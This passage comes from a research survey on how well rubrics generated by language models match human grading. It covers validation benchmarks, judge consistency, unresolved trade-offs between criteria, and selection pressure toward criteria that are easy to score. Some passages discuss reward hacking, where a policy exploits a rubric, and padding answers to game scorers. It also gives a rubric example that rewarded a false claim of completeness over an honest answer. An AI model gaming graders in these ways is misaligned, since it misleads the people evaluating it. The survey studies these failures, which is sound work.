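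RACE and RARE therefore support using different criteria rather than more criteria. EvoRubric shows that accumulating some criteria can still help, since removing its memory lowered the 8B policy's HealthBench score from 45.1 to 42.3. That memory holds at most ten criteria, so once it is full, EvoRubric must drop an old criterion to add a new one.

New criteria may still test the same dimensions as the old ones. RARE's rubric went from checking that a story contains the requested elements to checking that its events make sense, which looks like a new dimension. RACE's rectangle example looks like a refinement of an existing one. Tian and colleagues sorted 5,273 replacements by topic and found that 59.5% concerned narrative function, concrete scene details or progression, but that count doesn't show how many of those topics the old rubrics already covered.

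## Checking learned rubrics against human judgement

Researchers check in four ways whether people would grade by the criteria in a learned rubric, and a rubric can pass one test while failing another. These checks are needed because benchmark gains show only that training on the rubric helped, and sorting new criteria by topic shows only what they are about.

| Test | What researchers compare | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
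|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Generated criteria and an expert's criteria for the same prompt | The rubric covers what the expert thought of | Whether a judge can apply the criteria, and whether the expert missed any |
| Scores | Grades for the same answers under both rubrics | Both rubrics order these answers alike | Whether the expert's rubric is right, and what happens with other answers |
| Preference | The answer that wins under the rubric and the answer people chose | The rubric predicts people's choices on these pairs | Why people chose as they did |
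| Training | Answers from models trained with different rubrics, as ranked by people | Training with this rubric led to answers people like better | Which criteria were responsible |

The score test needs several answers to each prompt. *GenRubric* (2026) applies it to 700 prompts with expert rubrics, 300 of them from HealthBench and the rest from finance, law and research questions. Eight models answer each prompt, a judge grades the answers with both rubrics, and the evaluation compares the two rankings. One of its measures is Spearman's rank correlation, which for rankings without ties is

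$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of answer $i$, and $n$ is the number of answers. If two rubrics rank eight answers identically except that the top two are swapped, $\rho$ is 0.98, even though the rubrics have different top answers. *GenRubric* therefore also measures how often the generated rubric's top answer is among the expert rubric's top answers.

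If researchers pooled scores across prompts, two rubrics could correlate just because both gave low scores on hard prompts. Differences in difficulty between criteria may also partly explain a result in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where a predictor given only the text of a rubric, without the answer, predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. Ranking answers to the same prompt removes the effect of prompt difficulty, but the two rubrics still share a judge. If the judge favours long answers whatever the rubric, the rankings will agree partly for that reason.

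The tests can give different results for the same system. Dhole and Agichtein found that closer similarity to physicians' criteria didn't necessarily mean better grading. In the RACE experiments, a conventional reward model was far better than RACE's rubrics at identifying preferred answers, yet training with it produced a worse policy. A small edit to a rubric can pass every benchmark check but change verdicts on prompts the benchmark doesn't cover.

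Most of the training results in earlier sections come from model judges or answer keys rather than people, and the human comparisons for RARE and EvoRubric were small. A trained model's win also depends on the judge, the training settings and the baseline, so it's weak evidence about any particular criterion.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A rubric can pass the preference test and fail the criteria test. Suppose an expert grades answers to the insulin prompt with the four criteria from the first section: the reason for insulin (5 points), safety monitoring (7), the fear of needles (6) and fabricated clinical information (−8). A generator writes only two criteria, worth 1 point each, one for being longer than 200 words and one for having headings.

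| Answer | What it contains | Expert score | Over 200 words? | Headings? | Generated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reason, monitoring, fear of needles | 1.00 | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| B | Reason, monitoring | 0.67 | Yes | No | 0.5 |
| C | Reason | 0.28 | No | No | 0.0 |

People prefer A to B, B to C and A to C because the preferred answers help the patient more. The generated rubric gets all three pairs right, so its preference accuracy is 100%, but it contains none of the expert's criteria, so its recall is 0%. It also passes the score test, because it puts the answers in the same order as the expert's rubric.

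A fourth answer, D, is long, has headings and covers all three topics, but invents a clinical detail. It scores 10 of 18 points, or 0.56, on the expert's rubric, which puts it below B, but it gets full marks on the generated rubric. A single comparison of B with D would expose the problem, but a benchmark made up of answers like A, B and C would never contain such a pair.

### RubricBench

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, set out to collect pairs in which appearance and quality come apart. SVR and RubricDuo, two systems discussed earlier, both used the resulting benchmark. It contains 1,147 pairs from three existing collections, and about 60% of them concern general chat or coding. Each pair meets at least one of three conditions:

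- The instruction makes several demands, some of them unstated.
- The worse answer looks better because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors when evaluating the pair.

For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged the lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six criteria, including some that the instruction only implies, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people.

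Zhang and colleagues then had judges choose the better answer without a rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gain from human rubric, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
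| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The paper describes the gain as 27%, but the figure is in percentage points. For DeepSeek-v3.2, going from 57.8% to 84.9% is a relative gain of 47%. The average across the seven judges is about 26 points. (The published gain for GPT-OSS-120B is 27.3, but its two accuracies differ by 28.3.)

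Without a rubric, two of the judges scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The selection of pairs explains this, because a judge that relies on length or polish will be wrong more often than right when the worse answer is usually longer or more polished. The figures therefore measure how judges handle misleading pairs and would overstate their error rate in ordinary use. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS-120B did far better on more general benchmarks, even without a rubric.

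The gap was largest on safety pairs. With one prompting method, Gemini-3-Flash was 25.3% accurate on these pairs when it wrote the rubric and 91.3% accurate with the human rubric. There are only about 80 such pairs, but a 66-point difference is too large to be chance. A published example suggests a reason. When a user requested explicit content about a real person, the human rubric required a refusal, but the generated rubric listed the details the user had asked for, so a refusal lost points for leaving them out.

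### Criteria that generators miss and add

Zhang and colleagues also ran the criteria test on five published methods, using them as prompts for general-purpose models. Auto-Rubric and OpenRubrics are described in earlier sections. The other three, CheckEval, RocketEval and TICK, also turn an instruction into a checklist. Recall is the share of human criteria that at least one generated criterion matches. The last column shows the share of generated criteria that match no human criterion.

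| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |

CheckEval probably has the highest recall because it starts from broad criteria that people selected. But with DeepSeek-v3.2 as judge, its preference accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 57.8% for OpenRubrics, so recovering more of the human criteria didn't guarantee better choices.

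Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched criteria a "hallucination rate", which is too harsh because it includes sensible criteria the annotators didn't think of and broader versions of ones they did write. Karkehabadi and colleagues' measure for legal work had the same limitation.

The matching is only moderately reliable. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B decided whether two criteria matched, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. Most generated criteria have no match, so a model that labelled every criterion unmatched might have agreed with people nearly as often.

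In a second analysis, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the necessity of 574 human criteria and 732 generated ones, from 1 for a requirement with no basis in the instruction to 5 for an essential one. It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. It also rated how rigid each criterion was, with 5 for exact demands such as a word count or a fixed phrase. It gave that rating to 12.8% of the generated criteria and 7.7% of the human ones. Rigidity and necessity were more strongly correlated in the human rubrics (0.31) than in the generated ones (0.13).

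The difference in low-necessity criteria is too large to be due to sampling, but the ratings come from a model, and some look doubtful. The model rated one in ten human criteria as baseless, even though two annotators and a reviewer had agreed on every one. Average necessity was similar, at 3.83 for human criteria and 3.68 for generated ones. Generators seem to add more unnecessary criteria, but most of their criteria are reasonable.

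A rubric can look reasonable and still reverse a verdict. In one case, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to the format used by the database system MongoDB and handles "all the cases", which no short program can do. The human rubric requires an answer to state this limit, define the subset it supports and implement that subset. The generated rubric requires complete coverage, as well as a particular software library and code structure.

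One answer offers a partial converter but falsely claims that it handles everything. The other says that full conversion isn't feasible and handles a stated subset. The human rubric favours the second, honest answer, but the generated rubric favours the first. The same kind of reversal occurs when a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The generated rubric rewards a correct calculation at an invented rate of 3% and penalises an answer that asks for the real rate.

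In both cases, the generator listed the parts of a complete response without accounting for a problem with the request itself. An approach that compares answers might do better, because one of the two answers points out the problem. But it could also turn the difference between them into a criterion that penalizes refusing.

### More computation

Zhang and colleagues found that generating more rubrics per instruction did not improve accuracy, as it should have if generators were overlooking criteria by chance. When the number rose from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the models refine their rubrics over further rounds also made little difference. GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 45.7% and Gemini-3-Flash from 58.0% to 58.2%.

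Adding human criteria raised Gemini-3-Flash's score. It scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. Two human criteria gave a higher score than 32 generated rubrics.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because each additional human criterion adds new information, while another sample from the same model may repeat earlier ones. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' legal experiments, searching a task in different ways recovered more expert criteria than repeating one kind of search. Extra computation might help more if a system used it to search in different ways.

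SVR's results on this benchmark showed that human preference data can also close most of the accuracy gap with human rubrics. But SVR and the human rubrics often gave different verdicts on individual pairs, despite their similar accuracy.

Even with human rubrics, the best judges chose the wrong answer on about 15% of pairs. Some errors came from how judges applied the criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, but chose that answer anyway because its explanation was better. In another, the rubric required the name of a real professional quarterback. Neither answer gave one, and the judge decided by counting the other criteria. So a rubric can pass the criteria test perfectly and still lead to the wrong choice.

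### Consistent judges and scored coverage

Many studies report that a judge gives similar scores when it repeats a grading task. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examined this for criteria that models had written themselves, using a framework called GER-Eval. The models produced understandable criteria suited to the task, and each model applied its own criteria reliably, though less so on tasks that required factual knowledge. Agreement between models was less consistent. GPT-4o agreed with other models more than Llama did, and its criteria transferred better.

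Consistency limits how well a judge can agree with people, but it doesn't show that the judge does agree. In classical test theory, which treats each score as a true value plus random error, the correlation between judge and human scores can't exceed

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_{JJ}\, r_{HH}}$$

where $r_{JJ}$ and $r_{HH}$ are the correlations of each side's scores with its own repeated scores. If a judge's repeated scores correlate at 0.81, the limit is 0.9 even when the human scores contain no error. There is no corresponding minimum. A judge that always rewards length has perfect consistency and may have no relation to quality.

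The weaker agreement between models is another reason for caution about EvoRubric's agreement reward, which compares rubrics from a single model. Comparing rubrics from several models would be a harder test.

Other evaluations combine human standards with a model that checks whether a rubric meets them. *SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) grades how AI agents use "skills", packaged instructions for a procedure, often with scripts and checks. An agent can reach the right result after using the wrong skill or skipping a step, so the rubrics grade the process separately from the outcome. The system writes a first rubric for each task, applies it to real attempts and proposes small corrections. It accepts a correction only if the revised rubric does better on attempts that the system didn't use to write the correction.

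To test the rubrics, human annotators listed the right skills, the necessary steps and their order, and the final checks for each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged how many of these points each rubric could assess. Across 50 test cases, average coverage rose from 71.56% for the first rubrics to 83.70% for the final ones. The share of requirements without support in the task fell from 2% to zero. This share counts only wrong or irrelevant requirements, so it is narrower than RubricBench's unmatched share and the two aren't comparable.

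Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a model-assisted audit based on human standards, not a new human study. Nobody checked Gemini's coverage decisions against human ones, and more explicit wording might make a point look covered when it isn't. The task may also be easier than RubricBench's, because the generator could read the correct skills, which state many of the steps that the annotators later listed. RubricBench's generators had to infer unstated requirements from the instruction.

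Decisions about whole attempts provide more direct evidence. The final rubrics matched the human standard on whether to accept or reject an attempt in 48 of 50 cases (96%), up from 41 (82%).

The training results also favour the final rubrics, but they don't involve human preferences. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on attempts that had passed both a program's check and the rubric. The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 8% before training, 16% after training with the first rubrics and 24% with the final ones. The corresponding rates for the 9-billion-parameter model were 14%, 28% and 32%. If the test again had 50 cases, as the round figures suggest, the final rubrics led to four more successes than the first ones for the smaller model and two more for the larger.

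### Grading independently or approving a grade

Asking people to check a model's grades takes less work than having them grade from scratch, but it measures whether they accept the grades rather than whether they would have given the same ones. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the easier method. It trained models to revise their own writing, using rubrics that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. To validate the grading, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each scored an answer to each of 100 tasks, half creative writing and half reports, and gave reasons. Three human experts then said whether they agreed with both the scores and the reasons. On average, they agreed in 90.3% of cases.

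An expert who would have given an answer 6 out of 10 might accept an 8 if the judge justified it plausibly. The judges' average scores suggest some leniency of this kind. On the task-specific criteria, Gemini's scores averaged 0.89 out of 1, GPT-5's 0.82 and DeepSeek's 0.81, yet the experts endorsed between 89% and 92% of each judge's evaluations. They seem to have accepted a range of scores, which is reasonable for creative writing but makes 90% agreement easier to reach than it sounds. Approving a score also doesn't show that the rubric contained the right criteria.

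Liu and colleagues could have tested for this by showing the experts some deliberately altered scores. If the experts had approved most of those as well, the 90% would have meant little.

Zhang and colleagues used a stricter design for a sample of 100 RubricBench pairs. Two people chose the better answer in each pair themselves, instead of approving a judge's verdict. They followed either the human rubric or one that Gemini had written. The table shows how often the two people and Gemini matched the benchmark's preference labels.

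| Who graded | With the human rubric | With Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing Gemini with human judges raised accuracy by 9 or 7 points, depending on the rubric. Replacing Gemini's rubric with the human one raised it by 31 or 29 points, depending on the judge. On these pairs, the criteria were therefore a bigger problem than the judge's ability to apply them. The human judges had to follow the rubric they were given, so their 61% accuracy with Gemini's rubric shows how much a poor rubric can lower a careful grader's accuracy, not what they would have chosen freely.

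The 92% here is the accuracy of people's own choices against existing labels, whereas the 90% in R²-Write is how often experts accepted a judgement they were shown, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### People revise their criteria

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people change their criteria while grading, whereas all of the comparisons above treat those criteria as settled. Shankar and colleagues built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and a model then writes several checks for each one, either as code or as instructions for a judge. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the checks that best match these marks, failing the bad outputs and passing the good ones.

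Nine people who used language models in their work tried the tool on a task adapted from a real application. They could start by asking for suggested criteria, writing their own or grading some outputs. Seeing outputs led people to change their criteria, and even those who had started by grading kept refining theirs as they read more. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging any outputs.

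The study was qualitative and had only nine participants and one task, so it doesn't show how much criteria usually change. It also doesn't show that later criteria are better. A grader who sees many mediocre outputs might lower the standard or fixate on a minor recurring fault.

RubricBench's annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, so they couldn't tailor them to an answer they already liked. But this also excluded criteria that a person would think of only after reading an answer, which is a problem for the criteria test. Some of the generated criteria that don't match any human-written ones might be criteria the annotators would have added later. Asking the annotators to accept or reject each unmatched criterion would show how many.

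The objection has limits, because the criteria written in advance raised most judges' accuracy above 80%, so people can evidently anticipate much of what matters. As a compromise, experts could revise a rubric while grading one set of answers, then freeze it and test it on another set. Drift also gives some support to rubric generators that compare answers, since people too seem to find criteria by looking at actual outputs.

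### Rubrics that don't determine a winner

A judge can also agree with people when its rubric doesn't favour either answer. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric lists four criteria but not their relative importance.

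| Criterion | A | B | Weight, first version | Weight, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

With the first set of weights, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30, and with the second, B wins by the same margin. The rubric allows both. In general, let $x$ list the differences between the answers on each criterion, with 1 where only A passes, −1 where only B passes and 0 where they tie. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports A only if A wins under all of them:

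$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^\top x > 0$$

The rubric supports B only if the maximum difference is below zero. Here the difference can be anything from −0.4 to 0.4, so the rubric supports neither A nor B. If people prefer A and the judge chooses A, that counts as a success in the preference test, but the judge had to supply a priority that the rubric doesn't contain. Pan and colleagues call it "silent value completion" when a judge does this without saying so.

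TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, measures how often judges name a winner when each answer has some advantage. Judges received the exact result on each of five criteria and a rule: an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise the judge must not name a winner. Six open models, running without a reasoning step, applied the rule perfectly when one answer was better or the two were equal. But in the 1,345 pairs where each answer had some advantage, they named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer after the order was reversed, it chose the one that passed more criteria, although the instructions prohibited majority voting.

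Turning on reasoning mostly solved this problem. In a separate test covering every possible combination of results, models with reasoning broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. But reasoning didn't supply missing priorities. When GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, read the answers themselves and had no rule for trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgements on conflicting pairs, and 119 of those judgements didn't state the priority that the choice depended on.

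These pairs are artificial, and conflicts may be less common in practice. Pan and colleagues also analysed 30,425 human comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare two models on four broad criteria and then choose an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When people also had a clear overall preference, they preferred that model more than 99% of the time.

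Longer and more detailed rubrics should produce more conflicts between criteria. Suppose two answers differ on $m$ criteria, and each difference independently has an equal chance of favouring either answer. The probability that they all favour the same answer is $2^{1-m}$, which is 50% for two differences, 12.5% for four and 0.2% for ten. Real criteria tend to agree more than this, but as a system adds criteria, more of its verdicts will still depend on the weights.

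A rubric with explicit weights, such as HealthBench's, always gives a winner or a tie. The objection therefore applies mainly to unweighted rubrics like RubricBench's and to judges that read a whole rubric and give one rating, the variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. Explicit weights make the priorities visible, but someone still has to justify the weights. Preference data can help, as SVR's learned weights showed.

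It also matters whose judgement the rubric has to match. In MultiPref, another dataset that Pan and colleagues analysed, four people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also chose an overall winner. They applied the strict rule from TradeoffBench to these ratings. On 2,707 comparisons, a person's own ratings predicted the wrong overall winner in 16 cases (0.6%), while the average ratings of the other three people did so in 780 (28.8%). Using just one other person's ratings gave a similar gap, so averaging wasn't the cause.

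The 0.6% may make the rubric look better than it is, because people probably adjust their ratings to fit the answer they like. The 28.8% is harder to dismiss, because the criteria, rule and answers stayed the same and only the person rating the answers changed. Diederich and colleagues' essay readers also disagreed widely. Without knowing how often people agree with one another on the same pairs, we can't easily judge whether a rubric that gets a quarter of one person's choices wrong is a bad rubric.

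## Drift toward what is easy to score

Drift toward what is easy to score happens when generated criteria shift from what matters to what a judge can check reliably. Suppose a criterion for the insulin prompt requires that the answer make the patient less afraid of needles. After several rounds of selection and rewriting, it is replaced by one requiring that the answer give the length of a modern needle in millimetres. A judge will rarely score the new criterion incorrectly, but an answer can meet it without helping the patient.

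Drift toward what is easy to score changes the criteria, and it can happen before anyone trains a policy on them. Reward hacking is a change in the policy, which can learn to exploit a rubric that stays the same. The "criteria drift" that Shankar and colleagues observed is a change in people's standards as they read more outputs, and it may be an improvement. Drift toward easily scored criteria can make reward hacking easier, because a policy can learn to include a needle length much faster than it can learn to reassure someone.

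Essay-scoring software ran into a similar problem long before language models. In the 1960s, Ellis Page's Project Essay Grade predicted teachers' grades from features a computer could count, including essay length. Longer essays did tend to get better grades, and length was far easier to measure than the quality of an argument. Decades later, Les Perelman of MIT showed that a newer program, e-rater, would give a top mark to a long essay he had padded with nonsense.

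### Why selection can favour the wrong criterion

The argument that learned rubrics will drift has four premises:

1. A system keeps the criteria that best separate better answers from worse ones.
2. It measures this separation through a judge's verdicts.
3. The judge reads some qualities less reliably than others.
4. Unreliable reading shrinks the measured separation.

If all four hold, a useful criterion can lose to a less useful one that the judge reads well. The size of the effect follows from a simple model of judge error. Suppose a share $p_+$ of the better answers and a share $p_-$ of the worse ones truly meet a criterion, and the judge gives the right verdict with probability $a$ in every case. If a share $p$ of answers meet the criterion, the judge passes a share $(1-a) + (2a-1)p$, which includes its mistakes. Subtracting the two pass rates gives

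$$\text{measured gap} = (2a-1)\,(p_+ - p_-)$$

A judge that is always right measures the true gap, and one that guesses measures zero. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Criterion | True gap | Judge's accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would make the patient less afraid of needles | 0.6 | 65% | 0.18 |
| Gives the length of a modern needle | 0.3 | 95% | 0.27 |

The first criterion separates the answers twice as well, but the system would keep the second. It would keep the first only if the judge were right about the patient's fear more than 72.5% of the time. Grading more answers would make the wrong choice more certain, because the estimates would settle at 0.18 for the first criterion and 0.27 for the second.

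Repeated selection makes the effect larger. Suppose a pool starts with equal numbers of easy and hard criteria, and each kind multiplies in proportion to its measured gap. After five rounds, 88% of the pool would be easy criteria. If the system could use the true gaps instead, 97% would be hard criteria.

Grading each answer several times would help if the judge's errors were independent. A majority vote of five would raise 65% accuracy to 76%, just enough to put the criterion on fear ahead, by 0.32 to 0.30. But judges tend to repeat their errors. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing and refining rubrics. When GPT-5 mini repeated its grading eight times in that study, its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. On a subset of 367 criteria, they matched experts' verdicts only 72.5% of the time. Because the judge's verdicts varied so little, a majority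 vote would correct few of its mistakes.

The first premise doesn't hold for every system. DR Tulu keeps the criteria whose scores vary most among current answers, and random errors increase that variation. If 90% of answers meet a criterion, correct verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.3. A judge with 65% accuracy would pass only 62% of the answers, which raises the standard deviation to 0.49. A rule like DR Tulu's could therefore favour criteria that the judge scores inaccurately. The drift argument applies to systems that compare the verdicts with an outside reference, such as a preference label or an expert's answer.

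The third premise is plausible but has little direct support. Rezaei and colleagues found judges slightly less accurate on expert prompts than on general ones, but this is little evidence of how accurately they grade particular qualities. Tkachenko and colleagues describe a criterion that applied only if an answer mentioned that the anaesthetic lidocaine is an essential medicine. The judge failed an answer that never mentioned this, apparently because it mishandled the condition. A proper test could use the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench to compare a judge's accuracy on criteria about facts, tone and context.

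Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of error the judge makes. If a judge calls every long answer thorough, and the better answers happen to be longer, its mistakes widen the measured gap between better and worse answers. A criterion can therefore also survive because the judge consistently misreads it. This is another form of the problem of telling correctness from length.

### A generator that earns more for wider gaps

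The rubric generator in *EvoLM* (May 2026) closely fits the first two premises. One Qwen3-8B model is both the policy and the generator, and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B is the judge. Training alternates between 50 steps for the policy, which learns from rubric scores, and 50 steps for the generator, which learns from pairs of answers. In each pair, the method treats the current policy's answer as better than one the policy gave to the same question 20 to 100 steps earlier, so nobody has to label the pairs.

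The theory behind the method treats the rubric as a hidden cause of the preference. For a question $q$, rubric $r$, later answer $a^+$ and earlier answer $a^-$, it models the probability of preferring the later answer as

$$P(a^+ \succ a^- \mid q, r) = \sigma\big(J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score between 0 and 1, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. A rubric explains the preference better when it puts the two scores further apart in the right order. In practice the generator earns the difference itself, plus a bonus for correct formatting:

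$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

$F$ is 1 if the rubric has the required format and 0 otherwise. A well-formed rubric that leads the judge to give the later answer 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5 earns 0.51.

This reward can cause drift through the criteria's weights as well as their wording. If the judge follows the weights, which add up to about 1, the difference in scores is a weighted average of the criteria's measured gaps. With equal weights, the two needle criteria in the table would give a difference of 0.225. Moving nearly all the weight to the criterion on needle length would raise it to almost 0.27.

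The pairs can also reinforce whatever the policy has just learned. If it learned from earlier rubrics to add headings, later answers will have more of them. A criterion that requires headings will then identify the later answer and earn a reward, even if the headings are useless.

*EvoLM* tracked the criteria that the generator wrote for 100 fixed prompts. "Label-only" criteria have 40 characters or fewer, such as "Flow and Coherence".

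| | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Step 100 | Step 500 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria per rubric | 5.0 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Characters per criterion | 57 | 59 | 84 | 112 |
| Label-only criteria | 21.9% | 23.5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Criteria with specific expected values | 6.9% | 6.9% | 9.6% | 19.3% |
| Criteria that check explicit constraints | 7.7% | 7.5% | 15.9% | 20.3% |

The number of criteria stayed at about three to four during training, while their wording became longer and more specific. These figures come from a program that searched for numbers, formulas and certain words, so they measure the form of the criteria, not their quality.

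The generator's instructions explain part of the trend. When a question has a short answer, the generator is instructed to put that answer in a criterion with a very high weight, such as 0.8. A second run used instructions that omitted this advice and called for five to ten criteria. Between steps 100 and 1,000 of that run, the share with specific values rose only from 5.1% to 7.3%, and the number of criteria per rubric rose from 4.9 to 11.4. The share that checked explicit constraints rose under both sets of instructions, from 9.8% to 17.2% in the second run, so the growing emphasis on constraints is the more robust finding.

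Training a generator doesn't always have this effect. When *EvoLM* reran RLCER, which rewards criteria that predict correct answers, the share of label-only criteria rose from 15.3% to 28.1%, and specific values remained rare. That run used only mathematics problems, so the reward may not be the only reason for the difference.

### What the new criteria leave out

One test prompt asks for a three-paragraph summary about AI in software development, with titles in square brackets, "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph, and neither of two forbidden words. The untrained model's rubric gave half its weight to these constraints and half to audience, content and flow. The trained model's rubric gave 80% to the constraints and 20% to content, so a summary that met every constraint but contained nothing useful could score 0.80. *EvoLM* explains that content gets less weight because a small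 judge can check constraints more reliably, which is almost exactly what one would expect from the drift argument.

Another prompt comes from someone who feels a constant sense of dread and wants help understanding it. At step 100, the rubric gave 40% of its weight to explaining dread and 30% to clear, empathetic language. By step 1,000, it gave 60% to addressing the feeling and offering coping strategies, such as grounding techniques or professional help, 30% to possible causes, and 10% to an empathetic tone. A list of techniques is easier to recognise than a good explanation, which is what the person had asked for.

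A third prompt requests a 500-word article by an Austrian Muslim woman, with placeholders for anecdotes, quotations and hypothetical scenarios. The early rubric included coherence and word count. The final one dropped both and gave 60% of its weight to the section titles and placeholders. How easy a criterion is to score depends on the judge. A program can easily count 500 words, but a small language model finds it difficult, which may be why the word count disappeared. The final rubric also required two relevant anecdotes in one section, so a strict judge could penalise an answer for leaving the placeholders the user had asked for.

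These examples illustrate *EvoLM*'s account of its own rubrics but don't show how often important content disappears. The benchmark results are consistent with some drift. The policy trained on the trained generator's rubrics averaged 69.3% on twelve tests, compared with 67.5% for the policy trained on the untrained generator's rubrics. Much of that lead came from HumanEval+, a coding test, where the first policy scored 86.2% and the second 73.7%. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the twelve that tests open-ended answers, the first policy scored lower, at 42.2% compared with 45.9%. This is a single test, though, and several competing rubric-based methods scored lower on it than *EvoLM*.

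### Formatting rules in SibylSense's memory

Selection can favour superficial criteria even when the judge reads everything correctly. SibylSense scores a criterion by how much better an expert's answer does on it than the candidate answers. Xu and colleagues found that, before the system brought in harder candidates, the best medical criteria in its memory included several formatting rules. One rewarded a single paragraph without markdown, the symbols that produce headings and bold text. Others called for plain text without mathematical notation, or for no more than three paragraphs. Criteria in this category scored as high as 1.000, the maximum.

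The experts probably wrote in plain prose while the candidates used markdown, so the judge may have read the formatting correctly. A criterion with the maximum score separates the two sets of answers perfectly, but a formatting rule doesn't show which treatment is right.

Judge error therefore limits how high a more important criterion can score. By the formula above, a criterion that the judge applies with 65% accuracy can't be expected to score above 0.30, even if it separates the answers perfectly. The criterion on comparing treatments, which entered the memory after the harder candidates, scored 0.583. Under the same simple model, the judge must have applied it with at least 79% accuracy. The judge can evidently assess some questions of clinical reasoning accurately enough for them to score high, although formatting still had an advantage.

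SibylSense selects criteria from every category, so formatting rules can't displace the rest, but some of them are certain to stay. Its optional penalty for unstable scores further favors criteria that are easy to score. The published memory shows which criteria scored well at one point, not whether the share of formatting rules was growing, so it supports the argument about selection more than it demonstrates drift. RubricBench found that models write more low-necessity criteria than people do, but this evidence is similarly limited because the paper doesn't track how criteria change under selection.

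### When a concrete criterion is better

A more concrete criterion can be an improvement. One of *EvoLM*'s test prompts, the rectangle question from the RACE experiments, asks for the largest area a rectangle with a perimeter of 48 can have. The untrained generator wrote criteria about whether the answer used a suitable method correctly, which a very small judge may be unable to tell. The trained generator gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer had the correct area, 144. The judge only has to look for that number, which is also what the user wanted.

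The formula supports this reply. If clearer wording raised the judge's accuracy on the patient's fear of needles from 65% to 95% without changing what the criterion tests, the measured gap would rise from 0.18 to 0.54, twice the gap for the length of the needle. The pressure that can produce drift therefore favors a clear version of an important criterion over an easy substitute. Drift becomes likely when the generator can't find such a version, perhaps because the quality is hard to describe precisely.

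*EvoLM* provides good evidence that its criteria helped the judge. On RewardBench2, where guessing scores about 25%, the judge Qwen3-1.7B was 26.2% accurate with the untrained generator's rubrics, 36.6% with GPT-4.1's and 46.0% with the trained generator's. Qwen3-8B, a better judge, gained slightly more, rising from 39.7% to 62.4%. It should have gained less if the criteria had merely suited the smaller judge's weaknesses. With Mistral-7B, however, accuracy on the same test fell from 30.1% to 28.7%.

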